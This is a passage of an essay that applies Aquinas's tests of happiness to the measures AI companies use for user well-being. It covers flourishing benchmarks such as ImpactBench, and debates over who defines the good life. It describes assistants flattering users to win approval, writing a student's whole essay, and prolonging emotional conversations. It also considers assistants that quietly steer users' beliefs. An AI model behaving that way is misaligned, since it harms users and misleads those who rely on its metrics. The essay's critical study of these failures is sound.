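Aquinas's account gives the company some support. In the English Dominicans' translation, *Of Those Things In Which Man’s Happiness Consists*, he calls honor "a sign and attestation" of excellence, and he thinks delight follows from having a good that suits a person. If honor and delight usually come from real goods, they are evidence of those goods.

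Praise and delight are weak evidence of a good, though, because both can occur without it. People praise those who don't deserve it, and they can delight in a good they only hope for, remember or imagine. A man who gives a thumbs-up to an AI assistant's plan for his café may be enjoying the thought of a full café, a year before anyone can know whether customers will come. Conversely, a woman may give a thumbs-down to a reply telling her to have a mole checked, although the advice saves her life.

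### Six measures of how users are doing

Aquinas wrote nothing about AI systems, and the companies that use these measures do not appeal to his tests. The table applies his arguments to these measures, using Shea and Dahm's names for the tests.

| Measure | Why it is not happiness | What it can be evidence of | What can raise it without helping the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratings | authenticity: a false answer can please | The reply was clear and close to what the user wanted. | flattery, false hope |
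| Time spent | finality: people use an assistant for the sake of something else | The user finds it useful or enjoyable. | habit, loneliness, slow or incomplete answers |
| Reported life satisfaction | self-sufficiency: a satisfied person can lack important goods | The user's life meets her own standards. | lower standards, deception |
| Income gained | finality: money is for what it buys | The user can afford more of what she needs. | overwork, dishonest earnings |
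| Followers gained | authenticity, internality, stability | People like something the user posted. | fake accounts, posts somebody else wrote |
| Scores over several domains of life | completeness, in Aquinas's strict sense | The user has some goods and lacks others. | a list that leaves out whatever is going badly |

Time spent is probably the worst of the six, since people may use an assistant for hours because it helps them or because it fails to. Income is better evidence of well-being than Aquinas's arguments against wealth might suggest, at least for poor people. If a woman who couldn't pay her rent now can, her life has very likely improved, even though money is only a means.

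### An assistant that wins its user more followers

Suppose a potter with 400 followers on social media asks an AI assistant to help her get more. The assistant works out which posts spread fastest, writes funny captions, and suggests that she film pots shattering, because people like to watch things break. Six months later she has 40,000 followers, so the assistant has succeeded by the measure she chose.

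Whether she is better off depends partly on what she wanted the followers for. If she wanted to sell pots, her sales would be a better measure, since people who came to watch pots break may not buy any. If she wanted other potters' respect, a dozen of them could give her more of it than 40,000 strangers. She may also simply enjoy being popular, and that pleasure counts for something.

Many of her new followers admire her sense of humor, but the assistant wrote the jokes, so their praise is a sign of an excellence she doesn't have. If she had learned to write her own captions and explain how glazes work, she might have gained as many followers and also a skill. That outcome seems better for her, but the follower count wouldn't reflect the difference.

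Her popularity also has drawbacks that the number doesn't measure. She makes fewer pots because she spends her afternoons filming, and strangers insult her. If the website changes how it recommends posts, she could lose most of her audience in a week.

The follower count was better evidence about her pots before the assistant tried to raise the count, because her first 400 followers had mostly seen the pots and liked them. Aquinas's account helps explain the change. Honor is a sign of excellence only when people are responding to excellence, and the assistant found another way to produce the honor. Thumbs-up clicks can become weaker evidence in the same way once a company trains a model to get more of them.

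### Testing answers for flourishing

Some researchers have tried to measure more than approval. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores AI models on seven domains of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, directed the research.

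Most of the domains come from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who looked for goods that nearly everyone wants and that people want for their own sake. The second criterion is very close to Aquinas's test of finality. Money does not meet it. Hilliard and colleagues agree that financial stability is not an end in itself, but they include it because it helps people keep the other goods.

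The test has four steps:

1. A model answers 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and the rest ask for advice.
2. Other AI models, playing experts in each domain, score the advice against a list of criteria, such as whether the user could act on it.
3. Experts in other domains also score any advice that is relevant to them. If a reply about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, for example, it gets a score for relationships too.
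4. The researchers combine the scores by taking a geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the matching root.

The last step uses a geometric mean, which penalizes imbalance. A model that scored 90 in one domain and 10 in another would have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. In practice the penalty was often small. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models, scored 72 overall, about one point below the ordinary average of its seven scores. Across all the models, the average score was 81 for finances and 35 for faith. Hilliard and colleagues set a target of 90 overall, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and no model reached it.

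A high score shows that a model answers factual questions correctly and gives advice that other AI models rate highly, but not that anyone's life improved. Many of the health questions come from exams in subjects such as anatomy, and a model could answer them all correctly without making any user healthier.

The scores also depend heavily on whose idea of a good life the judges use. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions to 20 models and had AI judges score the answers by a general standard and a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points lower on average by the Christian standard, and 31 points lower for faith. Skytland and colleagues say the models avoid theological commitments and rely on individual autonomy and the language of therapy.

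Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) gives newer results for 36 models, from June. The best scored 83 or 84 by the general standard and 78 by the Christian one. The average gap between the two standards had narrowed since December, but Gloo warns that this may only be because it tested different models.

### Testing whole conversations

A model can begin a conversation well and end it badly, which a test of single answers would miss. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a 2026 project that tests longer conversations. The project covers 809 kinds of behavior, 460 of them good for users and 349 bad. These behaviors concern people's minds, their social lives, and their physical and material circumstances, including their careers and finances.

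For each behavior, the researchers used AI to write three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. One AI model then played the user, making typing mistakes and pursuing a hidden aim that put pressure on the assistant. Another model judged whether the behavior had occurred. Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations.

| Area | Showed the good behavior | Avoided the bad behavior |
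|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The assistants did worst at helping people learn. In one conversation, an assistant asked for a student's own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and finally the whole essay. A real student might well have given it a thumbs-up. In emotional conversations, the assistants encouraged the user to keep talking in 98.3% of tests, which is another reason to distrust time spent as a measure of well-being.

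These figures come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't estimate how often assistants behave badly in ordinary use. When outside experts reviewed a sample, their majority view matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases, but on some behaviors the experts often disagreed with one another. MIT Media Lab calls its measures "behavioral proxies", since an assistant can pass a test of supporting people's agency without making anyone more independent.

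### Whether more domains are enough

Measuring several domains of well-being largely answers one of Aquinas's objections, that a rich person can still lack wisdom or health. A measure that covered character and health as well as income would detect what income alone misses.

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, define flourishing as the extent to which all parts of a person's life are good, including their community and surroundings. This resembles Boethius's definition of happiness as a state that brings all good things together. VanderWeele and Teubner add that nobody attains perfect flourishing in this life. In Aquinas's terms, they are measuring imperfect happiness, and he would not object in principle to listing the goods it requires.

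Aquinas argues in article 8 that even the whole created universe is a limited good. If he is right, adding an eighth or a twentieth domain to a measure of well-being would still leave people with something to desire. Including faith does not solve this problem, because the Flourishing AI Benchmark gives faith the same weight as finances, whereas Aquinas thinks people should want everything else for the sake of God. The Christian version of the benchmark comes closer to his view, because it measures, for instance, whether a reply about money treats it as something to use in the service of God and other people.

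Readers who reject article 8 still have to decide how the domains fit together. If money matters only for what it buys, scoring it separately seems to count the same benefit twice. The best reason to include a financial score is that it helps predict future well-being. A family with no savings may be healthy and cheerful today but homeless a few months later, so the score covers part of what Aquinas meant by stability.

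*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that the ranking of the models changed with the weight the researchers gave each part of the test, so they don't name a single best model. This seems wiser than combining everything into one number, since someone choosing a tutor for her son has good reason to care about different scores than someone choosing a budgeting tool.

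A list of domains can also make happiness look like a set of possessions, whereas Aquinas thinks it consists in activity. The student with the finished essay has something he lacked before, but he hasn't done the thinking. Of everything ImpactBench covers, learning and agency come closest to what Aquinas means by the happiness of this life, and the assistants did worst on them.

The most direct approach would be to measure AI products' effects on users, which neither benchmark does. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend randomized trials of these products and offer a questionnaire with two questions on each of six domains. But the participants would be rating their own lives, so people who had learned to expect little could still give high scores.

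### Who should define flourishing

Any measure of flourishing needs somebody to decide what flourishing is. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, think that users and their communities should decide. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI systems to support flourishing actively as well as avoid harm, and they accept that what people prefer often differs from what is good for them. People may prefer flattery to the truth, for example, or a quick answer to real understanding. Even so, they oppose building one account of the good life into the systems. Their argument is roughly this:

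1. Philosophers have disagreed about the good life for more than 2,500 years, and cultures still do.
2. Individuals often misjudge what will make them better off, but experts and institutions can be wrong too.
3. A few companies make systems that more than a billion people use.
4. If those companies build in a single account of the good life, they will spread its mistakes everywhere and may steer people without their noticing.
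5. People should therefore choose which goals a system helps them to pursue.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A man who wants to drink less might ask his AI assistant to argue with him whenever he orders wine. If he hadn't asked, and the assistant argued because its maker disapproved of wine, the same words would be an intrusion.

Aquinas tells people to take their view of human goods from the wise. A serious objection to using his tests in an AI system is that, in practice, a company or a government would choose who counts as wise. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires AI systems to reflect the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Officials who enforce such a law could also claim to know what is good for people.

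Leaving the definition to users also has problems. Someone who has learned to want very little may choose modest goals, and an assistant that only follows them will help her stay where she is. Most people will also never tell an assistant what they think a good life is, so its maker has to choose a default. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that no default is neutral. They also ask when a system may act for a user's long-term good by resisting what she says she wants, and they leave the question open.

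Aquinas's tests bear on whether a person can be wrong about her own happiness, while the objection to paternalism is about whether anyone else may overrule her. A doctor, for example, can be certain that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to take his cigarettes. Separating the two questions removes much of the conflict with Aquinas.

The test of internality gives a reason to respect people's choices. If happiness involves using one's own intellect and will, an assistant that made all the right decisions for someone would take away part of the happiness it was trying to give her. Aquinas would not have gone as far in this as Laukkonen and colleagues, since he thought good laws should help make people virtuous.

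### Having more and being more

Pope Leo XIV is much more willing to say what a good life is. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI and the human person, he warns against "having more" without "being more". People can have more income, followers and finished essays without becoming wiser, braver or better friends.

According to a commentary in the National Catholic Reporter, Leo thinks people flourish through health, virtue, dignified work, leisure, and friendship with God and their neighbors. He also says people often flourish through their limitations, not only in spite of them. People who can't do everything for themselves have to rely on one another, and both giving and receiving care are part of a good life. If he is right, an assistant could do every task better than a user's friends would and still leave her worse off, because she no longer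 needed to ask them for help.

Leo supports financial help for the poor in emergencies but does not want it to become the normal way for people to support themselves, because work also lets them develop skills, make friends and provide for others. A wage and a government payment of the same size would count as equally good on a measure of income, which leaves out these other benefits of work.

These points are easy to exaggerate. An illness may bring a family together, but curing it would usually be better. Many people also need more material goods before they can grow as people. Leo complains that parts of the world lack the equipment to save millions of lives while richer regions pay for enhancements. His warning applies best to people who already have enough, and Aquinas also thought the pursuit of wealth went wrong beyond that point.

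A user who does not share Leo's faith may reject part of his account, and she can do so easily because he argues openly for his conclusions in an encyclical, which she can stop reading. An assistant that quietly steered her towards the same conclusions would not give her the chance to reject them, even if they were true.

### Using the tests without overruling the user

A user who does not believe in God has little reason to demand a good that leaves nothing to desire. She can still accept most of Aquinas's other tests, some of them in a weaker form, as questions to ask about a goal:

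- Finality: what do I want this for?
- Authenticity: would it still be good if the people who praise me were mistaken?
- Internality: will I be doing something, or will it just happen to me?
- Purity: could getting it harm me or somebody else?
- Stability: how easily could I lose it?
- Self-sufficiency: what would I still lack if I got it?

An assistant could use these questions and still leave the decisions to the user. When the potter first asked for more followers, it could have asked what she wanted them for and suggested tracking sales as well. It could have mentioned that viewers would assume she had written its jokes, and offered to help her write her own. After a few months, it could have asked whether the followers had brought her what she hoped for.

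VanderWeele and Teubner similarly want AI products to ask people, after a certain amount of use, whether they would be better off doing something else, and to refer them more often to friends, teachers and counselors. VanderWeele, in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, adds that chatbots should regularly remind people that they are not human and might be wrong. Both also want developers to stop making companion chatbots, which goes well beyond asking questions because it would take the choice away from adults who want them.

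Asking people what their goals are for can annoy them. An assistant should simply tell a man when his train leaves, and save such questions for goals that will take up much of someone's life. The questions also aren't neutral, because asking the potter what followers are for suggests that they must serve some further purpose. But she can see the question and argue with it, which she could not do if the assistant secretly gave her worse advice about followers to protect her from fame.

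A user might tell an AI assistant that she wants fame for its own sake. The assistant could explain why Aquinas and others thought fame was not enough for happiness, and help her anyway, as long as she wasn't hurting anyone. The assistant's maker can fairly record that it did what she asked. To find out whether she is better off, the maker would have to learn how the rest of her life is going.
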